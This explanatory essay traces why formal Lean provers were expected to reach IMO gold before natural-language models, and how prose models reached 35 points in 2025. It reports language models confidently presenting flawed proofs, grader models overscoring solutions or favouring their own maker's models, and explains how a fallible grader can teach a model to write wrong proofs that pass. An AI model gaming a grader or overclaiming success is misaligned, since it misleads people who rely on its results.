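# Why formal provers were expected to reach olympiad gold before natural-language models, and why they did not

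## The olympiad and the two ways a machine can write a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems and write a complete proof for each. AI developers use the same problems to test how well their systems reason, and they have built two kinds of system to solve them. A formal prover writes its proof in a programming language, so that a computer can check every step. A natural-language reasoning model is a general language model trained to work through long chains of reasoning, and it writes its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, as a student would. Before July 2025, many researchers expected a formal prover to be the first machine to match a human gold medallist, for reasons related to what a computer can and cannot check about a proof.

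### How the contest works

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university, who work alone. On each of two consecutive days they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, with pens, rulers and compasses but no calculators, books or notes. The problems come from school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and the IMO says it plans each day's problems to progress from more accessible to very hard. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), countries should propose new problems that no other competition has used, so in principle no student or machine has seen them before.

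Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and graders award the points for the argument. Some problems ask for a number, but Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks progress in AI, notes that a correct number without a proof earns at most one point. A grader would therefore learn very little from comparing a final answer with an answer key.

People grade the scripts, which takes a long time. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes working as one of the coordinators whom the host country appoints to mark them. Before seeing any scripts, the coordinators solve the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress is worth. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, the first draft of the scheme took most of a day, and Chen then read scripts from about three in the afternoon until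 one in the morning. Team leaders read their own students' scripts in parallel, then meet the coordinators to agree a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up through two more senior coordinators to the Jury, which consists of all the team leaders.

A marking scheme does not settle how to grade every proof. In 2025 Chen's team argued at length over the penalty for a mistake that, as far as Chen recalls, no student made, while the scheme had no entry for several mistakes that students did make. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to grade, but a messy or unusual one requires the coordinators to decide whether it is valid, how big a gap is and how many points to deduct for it.

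Once the scores are final, the Jury sets the medal cutoffs. Normally at most half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, explains that since 2015 the Jury has debated the options using bar charts that show the medal numbers but hide the corresponding scores, so that leaders have less chance to vote for cutoffs that favour their own students.

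The cutoff therefore moves with the scores of that year's students. The IMO's *Results* table lists the gold cutoff as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists it as 29 in 2026. A score of 29 is four complete solutions plus one point, and 35 is five complete solutions with nothing on the sixth problem. In 2025, 45 contestants scored exactly 35. Chen found the first five problems that year surprisingly accessible and the sixth brutal.

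A "gold-level score" for a machine means a score at or above that year's human cutoff, so the standard changes as the cutoff does. Epoch AI calls medals a fickle metric because the cutoff depends only on how people score, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. An unchanged system could earn gold one year and silver the next.

### One proof, written twice

Here is a short theorem with a natural-language proof, meaning a proof in ordinary mathematical prose that a human or a model has to judge.

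*The sum of two even integers is even.* Let a and b be even. Then a = s + s and b = t + t for some integers s and t. So a + b = s + s + t + t = (s + t) + (s + t), which is an integer added to itself. Therefore a + b is even.

Here is a formal proof of the same theorem in Lean, the proof language that most formal systems in this field use. It adapts an example from a beginner's guide by the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024).

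```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that volunteers have formalized in Lean. It contains 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, according to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib*. The next two lines are the formal statement, which is the problem written in the proof language. They introduce two integers, a and b, assume that each is even (the labels `ha` and `hb` name these assumptions), and put the claim after the last colon outside the brackets. The word `by` begins the proof.

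Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The first `obtain` line takes the r for a, names it s, and stores the equation a = s + s under the label `hs`. The next line does the same for b, using the name t. To prove that a + b is even, the author must give a number that equals a + b when added to itself, and `use s + t` supplies s + t. The `rw` line (short for "rewrite") replaces a with s + s and b with t + t. This leaves the equation s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t), which `ring` proves by the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication.

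While the author types, Lean displays the facts available at that point and the goal still to be proved. The prose proof contains the same ideas in the same order. Its reader reorders s + s + t + t without noticing, but the Lean proof needs a command for that step.

### What the checker checks

Commands such as `ring` are small programs that search for a proof and write out what they find, in full, in a much simpler core language. A separate program, the proof checker (Lean users call it the kernel), accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a checker, explains in its section on trust that the search can be complicated and buggy because only the checker has to be right. A bug in `ring` can make a good proof fail, but a sound checker will still reject a false one.

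The checker is also small enough for outsiders to write their own. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs a range of these checkers over all of Mathlib, which is about 112 million lines when exported. Several accept all of it, the fastest in about a minute.

An author can still write `sorry` in place of a missing step, or add an axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one `sorry` introduces, so anyone can check whether its proof uses any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

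No tool guarantees that a formal statement matches the problem somebody had in mind. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean's checker establishes only whether the proof is valid.

If the theorem above mistakenly contained `Even (a + a)` instead of `Even (a + b)`, the checker would accept a one-line proof of a result that has nothing to do with b. A contradictory assumption would do more damage. If the theorem assumed that a is both even and odd, the checker would rightly accept a proof of any conclusion, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

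Definitions can mislead in the same way. The meaning of `Even` in a theorem depends entirely on its definition. The official Lean tutorial proves the same fact about even numbers using its own definition, a = 2 * b, and only for the natural numbers. That version is harmless, but a reader has to check it to know that. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated formula `TheRiemannHypothesis`, even if it doesn't express the famous statement about prime numbers.

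The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. When the stakes are high, as in competitions with large rewards, it recommends that a trusted person write the statement and that a separate tool check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. It still lists human error in the statement as a risk.

With even numbers, a reader can compare the two versions at a glance, but this is harder with the snail problem. Its formal statement has to define the grid, the hidden monsters and what it means for the snail to have a strategy that learns from failed attempts. It also has to contain the answer. The contest asks for the smallest number of attempts that always suffices, but a theorem has to be a definite claim, so somebody has to put a particular number into it before there is anything to prove.

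### Learning from a score: the example of Go

Both kinds of system acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good it was, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely.

The board game Go illustrates this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can learn the game by playing against itself, starting with moves that are close to random. The rules determine who won each game, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of −1. Training then makes the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. One game is weak evidence about any single move, since winners play bad moves too. But over millions of games, good moves appear on the winning side more often than bad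 ones, so the small adjustments come to favor good moves.

Before the program commits to a move, it searches. It tries out moves on an internal copy of the board, then the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and picks the move whose continuations look best. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 40,000 ways to play the next two moves and eight million ways to play the next three, so the program cannot follow them all. It relies on what it has learned to pick out a few promising moves and to estimate who is ahead. Search can also improve what the program has learned, because the move it chooses after a search is usually better than its first guess, and training can pull the first guess towards that move.

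A Lean proof fits this pattern closely. The position is the known facts and the open goal, a move is the next line of the proof, and the prover wins when no goal remains. In the example above, if the prover wrote `use s` instead of `use s + t`, the goal would become a + b = s + s. The assumptions don't imply this, so the search would have to back up and try another number.

### What goes in, what comes out, and who decides

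A formal prover starts from a formal statement, but olympiad problems are written in prose, so someone has to translate them first. For its formal prover AlphaProof, Google DeepMind (2025) had experts translate the problems into Lean by hand and turn the finished proofs back into prose. A natural-language model needs no such translation, and the company's Gemini model worked directly from the official problem text.

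A formal prover produces code like the nine lines above, but far longer and often hard for a person to follow. A natural-language model produces pages of prose that a mathematician can read in the usual way, though it leaves some steps to the reader and may have got them wrong.

A proof checker determines whether a formal proof is correct within seconds or minutes, and it gives the same result every time. Developers can use it during training as well as afterwards, on as many attempts as they can run. However, it only accepts or rejects, so a proof missing one step fails just as an empty file does.

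No such program exists for prose proofs. Coordinators grade them at the contest, but they cannot read the enormous number of attempts that a model makes in training. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI observed that the reinforcement learning behind language models' mathematical skill relied heavily on problems with short final answers, which a simple program can compare with a key. To reward a whole proof, developers need a grader model, which reads natural-language proofs and scores them. It can give partial credit for an unfinished argument, as a coordinator would, but it can also give full marks to a proof with a gap, and the system in training will then learn to write more proofs like that one.

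## The case that a proof checker would win the race

Some researchers expected formal provers to win because a proof checker needs little computation and never accepts a wrong proof. With that feedback, a prover could improve by search and self-training without human graders, as programs had done in Go. These researchers expected a prover to work through millions of practice problems while natural-language models still depended on human grading, and so to win the first machine gold.

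Different people supplied different steps of this argument between 2019 and 2025, and several of them had doubts about it.

### A contest with formal proofs at both ends

The race for a machine gold medal got its name from *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019), a post on the Lean community's forum. It linked to a new contest for AI developers to build a system that wins gold at the IMO. De Moura, a Microsoft researcher, had launched Lean in 2013. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won gold at the 1987 olympiad, replied that when the idea came up at a conference that April, "I just laughed". By September he thought a Lean program might manage "the occasional question", but he still considered gold a very lofty ambition.

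Under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, the AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof. The organizers called this the formal-to-formal version of the olympiad. Lean must check each proof within ten minutes, which the organizers took to be about as long as a human judge spends on a solution. The AI has the same time limit as a student and can use any amount of hardware, but it gets no internet access and no partial credit. The developers must release the AI as open source before the contest begins.

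The organizers said they wanted formal proofs to remove any ambiguity about the score, but their plan for winning also relied on the checker. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) reported that the organizers wanted Lean to approach a proof as other programs approach chess and Go, by following a tree of possible moves. Buzzard imagined a computer having "thousands and thousands of ideas" and rejecting them all until it stumbled on the right one. This only works if the checker can reject thousands of ideas with little compute.

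Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, a founder of the challenge, doubted that the comparison with board games fully held. He said that a Go player looks for the best move, whereas a mathematician first has to find the best game. De Moura expected Lean to "probably get a zero" if it entered that year.

The plan also needed worked examples, so the team asked mathematicians to write formal proofs of old olympiad problems. People outside the Lean community joined in. In *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL*, Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević (2020) describe a public collection of such proofs that their students in Belgrade maintain in Isabelle, another proof language.

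A conversation from May 2021 shows how firmly people assumed the formal route. In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, Rute (2021), who had worked on one of the early Lean provers, asked what would happen if a team ignored the rules and won anyway. Rute wrote that if a team "(miraculously)" succeeded with pure natural-language solutions, the result would make the cover of *Nature* or *Science*. Selsam replied that this would be "absolutely amazing" and that the committee would probably accept it as a win. Selsam described it as winning the prose version of the contest without going through the formal version, so both of them assumed that even a system that reads and writes prose would normally use a formal prover as an intermediate step.

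Two years later the trading firm XTX Markets offered a $10 million prize for an AI that reads olympiad problems and answers them in the same form as a human contestant. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, noted that the prize was for prose but still thought the best approach was "through formal-to-formal". Buzzard preferred a contest in prose because some problems ask the contestant to determine a set of numbers, and Buzzard had never worked out how to state such a problem in Lean without giving away the answer. This preference left open which kind of system would do best.

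### Why theorem proving looked like Go

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) of OpenAI argued that theorem proving resembles Go because a program can automatically determine whether an attempt succeeded and can generate its own training data. They also ran experiments with a prover, GPT-f, which wrote proofs in the Metamath language. Every step of a Metamath proof applies an earlier theorem by substituting expressions for its variables, so a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

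GPT-f combined a language model with a search. The model read the open goal and proposed 32 next steps. The checker discarded the invalid ones, and each valid step replaced the goal with new, ideally easier, goals. The program then picked the goal reached by the steps the model rated most likely and repeated the process, 128 times per attempt in most tests. GPT-f proved 56% of a set of theorems unseen in training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. The volunteers who run the Metamath library adopted some of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

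A smaller finding by Polu and Sutskever mattered more for the race to olympiad gold. They trained a model on the prover's own searches to estimate how promising a goal was, and the prover improved when it used these estimates to guide its search. They took this as a reason to "keep training on proofs generated by the prover".

Two years later the OpenAI team, now working in Lean, published *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), which described two ways the comparison with Go fails. First, a Go player chooses from a finite list of legal moves, but a line of a Lean proof can contain any mathematical expression. In the proof about even numbers above, the prover has to come up with `s + t` by itself. Second, a prover has no opponent. A Go program that plays against itself always meets a player of its own strength, so its training gets harder at the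 right pace. A prover works on a fixed set of statements, and if they are all too hard, it gets no reward and learns nothing.

A language model dealt with the first obstacle, since it can write new expressions. To replace the opponent, the team collected statements of widely varying difficulty, most of them without proofs. The prover tried them all, and the team used the checker to find the successful attempts. They retrained the model on these and ran it on the same statements again. On about 25,000 statements from Mathlib, this loop raised the number proved from 17,390 to 19,476 over nine versions of the model. The average proof became shorter, and by the end more than 90% of the training data came from the prover itself.

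More attempts alone might have achieved the same, so the team tested the effect of retraining separately. They generated 5,600 inequalities in seven levels of difficulty, supplied worked proofs only for a hundred separate, easy ones, and ran the loop with and without the retraining step. At the hardest level, the retrained prover solved six of the 800 problems, while the prover without retraining solved none, however many attempts it made. Six is a small yield, but the prover solved those problems only after learning from its own successes on easier ones.

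In OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), Polu, Han and Sutskever described their prover as very far from the best students, but hoped the method would help towards the IMO Grand Challenge. The team wrote 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand as extra training material, and the prover solved 100 of them. On the test half of miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems, it solved 36.6% with 64 attempts at each. The problems it solved included two adapted from the IMO, one in a much weaker form than the original. Polu and colleagues thought its main limitation was that it could not chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

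The method also lacked enough formal problem statements. A team can write 327 by hand, but not a million, and Polu and colleagues suggested that a machine might one day translate them from prose.

Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued for such a translator. Autoformalization is the translation of prose mathematics into a proof language by a model, and Szegedy wanted a system that would learn it with as little human help as possible. Far more mathematics exists in prose than in any proof language, so a good translator would give a prover an almost unlimited supply of exercises. Szegedy expected autoformalization to lead to general reasoning ability in all of mathematics and computer science. Mechvel (2020), in *Agda and machine learning*, a message to users of the proof language Agda, quotes the boldest passage,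 in which Szegedy predicts that automated systems will rival human reasoning "in the coming years" and that autoformalization is the fastest way there.

Szegedy conceded that autoformalization requires strong reasoning and a good command of language. This seems to make the plan circular, because the translator has to understand the mathematics it is meant to help a machine learn. AlphaProof avoided much of this difficulty because its practice problems didn't need to be accurate translations.

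### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined these ideas on a much larger scale. The company announced it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

To create AlphaProof's training exercises, the team used a version of Google's language model Gemini, specially trained for the purpose, to translate about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to a Nature Asia (2025) press release about the *Nature* paper. Many of them did not match the prose, but an exercise only has to be the right sort of difficulty. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog analysis that draws on a talk by the team member Thomas Hubert, explains that the mismatches did no harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite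 claim, and the checker judges a proof of it as reliably as any other. AlphaProof also tried to disprove each statement, so it could learn from translations that had turned out false.

A second language model proposes the steps in AlphaProof. The team first trained it on Mathlib, from which it learned how Lean proofs usually go.

The search method came from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, with lines of Lean in place of moves on a board. The language model generates a few possible lines, and Lean runs them and returns the resulting goals. The search mostly follows the branches that look promising, but also tries some it has hardly explored.

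Every accepted proof then went back into training. As the model improved, it could prove harder statements, and those proofs also became training data. AlphaProof went through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

At the contest, the team added one more stage, which Hubert apparently considers crucial. AlphaProof trained separately for each problem by generating variations, trying to prove them, and learning from each success until it could solve the original. A checker gives no reward for partial progress, so on a very hard problem the system would otherwise have had nothing to learn from until it had already succeeded. The easier variations supplied some rewards along the way.

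Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini suggested candidate answers (on the order of a hundred, according to Hubert's slides), and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Only the contest problems needed an accurate translation, so experts translated them by hand.

### Silver in July 2024

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of the algebra problems was the hardest of the contest, solved by only five of the 609 contestants. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks, for a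 total of 28 points, one short of gold.

The systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for others, far longer than olympiad contestants get. The IMO Grand Challenge allowed problems to be stated in Lean and set no limit on hardware, so translating the problems by hand would have been within its rules. Taking three days and keeping the code private would both have broken them.

Still, supporters of formal provers now had a result from a real olympiad. Five years after Buzzard laughed at the idea, a prover using the method they had proposed had come within a point of gold.

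Lemmata, writing before the 2025 contest, was less impressed by AlphaProof's solutions than by the score. Its proof of the hardest problem applied the given equation repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases, without establishing any general facts about the function. AlphaProof had found the key trick in the number theory problem, but OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general language model, could write a correct prose proof once Lemmata gave it that trick as a hint. This suggests the gap between the two kinds of system was smaller than the scores made it look.

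Lemmata nevertheless saw a large advantage for AlphaProof in being able to make as many attempts as it liked, because Lean would pick out a correct one. Somebody who collected a thousand prose proofs from a language model would have no good way of telling whether they were "99.9% junk or 100% junk". Lemmata thought this might make AlphaProof easier to scale up. Lemmata usually bet on specialized systems over general ones, but was not confident here, because a general model's broad knowledge might turn out to be very helpful with proofs.

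Google DeepMind had tried a natural-language system on the same six problems. In its announcement, the company gave that system one short paragraph, reported no score, and said that the results "showed great promise".

### Proof or bluff

In spring 2025, language models looked much better at mathematics than they had a year earlier, but mostly on contests with numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models could also write proofs, using the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. The models received the problems within hours of their release, so the solutions could not have been in the training data.

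Each model tried each problem four times. Four graders, all former national IMO team members or finalists in national team selection, marked the solutions against schemes the researchers had written. Two graders marked each solution independently.

None of the six models in the first round averaged more than 2 points out of 42. None of their 144 solutions earned full marks, though nearly all ended with a claim of success. Petrov and colleagues point out that students usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The models, however, presented unjustified steps and false assumptions with complete confidence. They often checked a pattern in a few small cases and then asserted it for all numbers.

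Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training on problems with short answers, which requires a model to put its final answer in a box where a program can find it. Rewarding final answers taught a habit that hurts in a proof. One problem asked for all whole numbers with a certain property. A model named QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, then concluded that the answer had to be a single number and put 2 in the box.

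The team also tried replacing the human graders with three models, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. Two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, consistently marked too high. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders had given them 0.9. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini. For people who thought prose proofs would always need human graders, these grading results were better evidence than the low scores.

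The scores are harder to interpret. No formal prover took the same test, so the comparison was with AlphaProof's result from the previous summer, and AlphaProof had spent up to three days on a problem. The language models made one attempt at a time and could not compare several and choose the best. Petrov and colleagues later collected 24 solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six dollars in total.

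### What people concluded in April

Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean developer, brought the paper *Proof or Bluff* to the Lean forum on April 1 (van Doorn, 2025). He thought the results supported his earlier argument that for complicated mathematical reasoning, "you need a trusted verifier (e.g. Lean)". Buzzard agreed. The answers he had seen from language models to the Putnam, a hard university competition, were also abysmal, whereas Google DeepMind had earned a respectable IMO score with Lean. He called a trusted verifier "a necessary tool to move these things beyond where they are now".

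In the same post, Van Doorn said he wasn't sure how strong the argument was, because it is easy to make a language model give a bad answer, and new techniques might produce much better answers. Buzzard, on the other hand, thought there was too little Lean code to train formal provers on.

Oliver Nash, who had advised the AlphaProof team on Lean, wrote that "our best chances for automatic theorem proving include using a proof checker", but warned against dismissing the alternatives. Nash argued that USA olympiad problems are so hard that they reveal little about a model's ability. Many good mathematicians who have never trained for olympiads would also do dismally on them. A score near zero does not show whether a model is hopeless at proofs or just below the level needed to earn points.

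Nash turned out to be right about this within hours, when Andy Jiang, another participant in the discussion, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the same test. Its score in the final version of the paper is 10.3 points, nearly all from the two easiest problems, with an average of 6.5 out of 7 on the first. The best of the earlier models, DeepSeek-R1, had scored 2 points. By the end of May, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 12.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the contest, but DeepSeek released the new R1 after the problems were public, so some of its improvement could come from having seen solutions.

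Jiang then proposed measuring progress by setting about a thousand proof problems from all areas of mathematics and having people mark every answer. Buzzard replied that this would be very difficult and expensive, and that "Humans really need to do the marking here". Myers compared the marking to checking an AI's claimed solution of an unsolved problem, where somebody has to read a great deal to find out whether it has any merit. Myers wrote that formal proofs would avoid this, although writing a thousand correct formal statements from all over mathematics would also be hard work.

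Testing a model takes a few thousand marked solutions at most, but training one takes far more. Petrov and colleagues had four experts mark 144 solutions in their first round, while AlphaProof's training set contained 80 million statements.

### How good the reward has to be

Most of the argument was sound. A checker cannot accept a wrong proof, AlphaProof had shown how far self-training on checked proofs could go, and human graders were scarce. But the conclusion that provers would be first also required an assumption that few people stated, that a model can only learn to write proofs from a reward that is never wrong. This assumption was the weak point. Three months after the discussion on the Lean forum, natural-language models from OpenAI and Google scored 35 points at the IMO, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, and OpenAI's model did so with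 no internet access or other tools.

The assumption was reasonable for the models of early 2025, because Lemmata's point about junk also applies to training. Suppose a grader model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. A weak model writes 10,000 proofs, and 10 of them are correct. The grader would accept 9 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones. More than 99% of the rewards would go to wrong proofs, so training on them would mostly teach the model to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts. A proof checker would accept only the 10 correct proofs.

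Now suppose the model improves and 3,000 of its 10,000 proofs are correct. The same grader, with the same error rates, accepts 2,700 correct proofs and 700 wrong ones, so about four in five rewards go to correct proofs. The benefit of a perfect reward therefore depends on how often the model is already right. In the first round of the USA olympiad test, models were never right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already getting the easiest problem nearly right every time, and a fallible grader would have been somewhat useful on problems of that level.

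The argument for provers left out the possibility that a model could reach that stage without a grader of proofs, for instance by training on problems with short answers. People should also have doubted the assumption because of Go, where training rewards the winner's bad moves too, and those errors average out over millions of games.

The comparison with Go has a limit here too. Errors average out only if they are roughly random, and the grader models in the USA olympiad test made errors in the same direction. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its highest marks to QwQ, whose human-graded average was 1.2 points. Petrov and colleagues suspected this was because QwQ's solutions were simple and easy to follow. A model trained on those marks would learn to write simple, readable, wrong proofs, and millions more examples would only make it better at writing them. So the people who distrusted graders had a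 good objection to the graders of early 2025. It was unclear whether developers could build better ones, but Justin Asher guessed the answer on the Lean forum. On April 3 Asher wrote that once one AI could do mathematics well, developers would probably train later models with "that first AI checking their work". Asher still expected formal proofs to become necessary eventually, when the machines' arguments grew too long for anyone to read.

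## What was predicted for the 2025 olympiad and what happened

The 2025 contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. In the weeks before it, at least two people published predictions specific enough to check afterwards. Both expected AlphaProof, the prover that had come one point short of gold in 2024, to finish far ahead of any general language model.

### The forecasts

The more detailed forecast, from Epoch AI, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, the last problems of each day and usually the hardest.

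The 70% depended heavily on which problems came up. AlphaProof had missed both combinatorics problems in 2024, and the author expected it to struggle again with any problem that long case-by-case calculation could not solve. But 2024 had been a bad year for it, since only three of the previous ten olympiads had contained two combinatorics problems that hard. On a more typical paper, AlphaProof could solve five problems by long calculation without any new ability, and nearly all of the 70% came from that scenario.

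The author's forecast for language models started from the USA olympiad, where the best public models could solve the easiest problem of each day. Google had also announced that Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of thought in parallel, had solved a medium problem there. A language model might solve four IMO problems in all if both medium problems were like that one, or two if both needed an original idea. The author had run OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times on a medium problem from the 2024 IMO that needed an original idea, and the model never solved it.

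Epoch AI gave no figure for a language model winning gold, but its other figures imply a chance of at most about 23%, a third of AlphaProof's. Solving five of the six problems requires solving problem 3 or problem 6, so the chance of five solutions could not exceed 5%. Four solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. Even if every model that solved three problems also solved a fourth, that would add only three tenths of 60%, or 18 percentage points. The author's real figure was presumably much lower than 23%.

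The other forecast, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), appeared on the Lean forum on 28 June. Jiang predicted that about thirty models, including the original DeepSeek-R1, would score between 1 and 7 points, and that the best general models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and perhaps o3-pro, would score between 8 and 21. Google's internal model would score 30 or more, "probably closer to 42", given how near to gold the company had come the year before. Jiang's reason was the familiar argument from perfect verification. Jiang was unsure how other provers would do, and thought it likely that OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI were building systems specially for the olympiad, which they might never mention if the scores were poor.

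The replies to Jiang's post show that people outside Google did not know whether AlphaProof would take part. Kelly Davis had heard that the team would publish a paper around the time of the contest, and thought a gold medal just beforehand would make sense as publicity. Patrick Massot had heard that the team did not want to compete, because gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this could be a bluff.

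### How many people expected it

Few others gave a date or a number. Selsam, Rute, Renshaw, Szegedy, van Doorn, Buzzard and Nash had all written, with varying confidence, that a proof checker was the natural or best way to get machines to prove things. Including Jiang and Epoch AI's author, most of these nine people worked with Lean or on formal provers, so they had already chosen that route.

Van Doorn, Nash and Buzzard had also expressed doubts in April. It is fair to say that many researchers around Lean, for whom the formal route was close to the default, expected formal provers to reach gold first. There is little evidence that AI researchers in general expected this.

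According to posts by Noam Brown of OpenAI, collected in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a round-up of reactions from that week, the IMO emailed OpenAI about two months before the contest about taking part in a formal version in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in prose, and Brown wrote that nobody approached the company about a prose version. This is indirect evidence that someone at the IMO also thought of machine entries as formal ones, at least in the spring.

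Traders on prediction markets thought an AI gold in 2025 was unlikely. Many forecasters at the time did not distinguish between a system like AlphaProof and a language model, so we can infer little from this about expectations for each route.

There is better evidence that hardly anyone expected a language model to win gold that summer. Brown said the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI, and that Alexander Wei, who led the work, had pursued an idea "few believed in". Wei's own record is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In 2021 he predicted that by July 2025 the best AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of school competition problems with short answers, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Models were scoring close to the maximum well before that date.

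### Four announcements in ten days

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduces Wei's statement that an experimental language model, trained with general-purpose methods, had scored 35 of 42 points. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the same score for Google's model in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

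The formal provers' results came later. ByteDance Seed (2025), the AI research group of the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported on 23 July that its Seed-Prover had earned 30 points, enough for a silver medal. The start-up Harmonic announced on 28 July that its prover Aristotle had solved five problems.

| System | Announced | Language of the proofs | Points | Time used | Who translated the statements | Who graded |
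|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | 19 July | Prose | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Nobody; it read the official text | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | 21 July | Prose | 35 | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Nobody; it read the official text | IMO coordinators |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | 23 July | Lean; a special language for geometry | 30 in the contest; five full solutions (worth 35) later | Three days, then four more for problem 1 | Human experts | The IMO certified the 30; Lean checked the later proof |
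| Harmonic's Aristotle | 28 July | Lean; a separate solver for geometry | No official mark; five full solutions (worth 35) | Not published | Harmonic's team, by hand | Proof-checking software; no human graders |

All four systems eventually solved the same five problems and missed problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column is left uncovered. Wei said OpenAI's model "knew" that it had no correct solution, and OpenAI did not submit one.

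People have reported Seed-Prover's score as both silver and gold because it finished one proof after the deadline. The companies working with the IMO had to submit by 18 July. By then Seed-Prover had fully solved problems 2, 3, 4 and 5, worth 28 points. For problem 1 it had found the right construction but no complete proof, and the graders gave it two points, for a total of 30. It completed that proof after four more days of search.

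*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports five solved problems in its summary, but its results table shows only four solved during the contest. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which is true only if the problem solved after the contest is counted. ByteDance was still calling its result an officially recognized silver in December, when it introduced *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025).

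The time Seed-Prover spent on each problem had little to do with how hard people found it. Its geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds once a person had entered the problem. Problem 5 took up to a day. Problems 3 and 4 took three days each, although problem 4 is fairly straightforward for a trained contestant. Problem 1, the easiest on the paper for people, took a week.

In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic team describes a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and many copies of the system running in parallel, but does not give the running time or cost. In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic stresses that the proofs needed no human checking, but people still had to check the hand translation of the problems into formal language.

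### How far apart the two routes were

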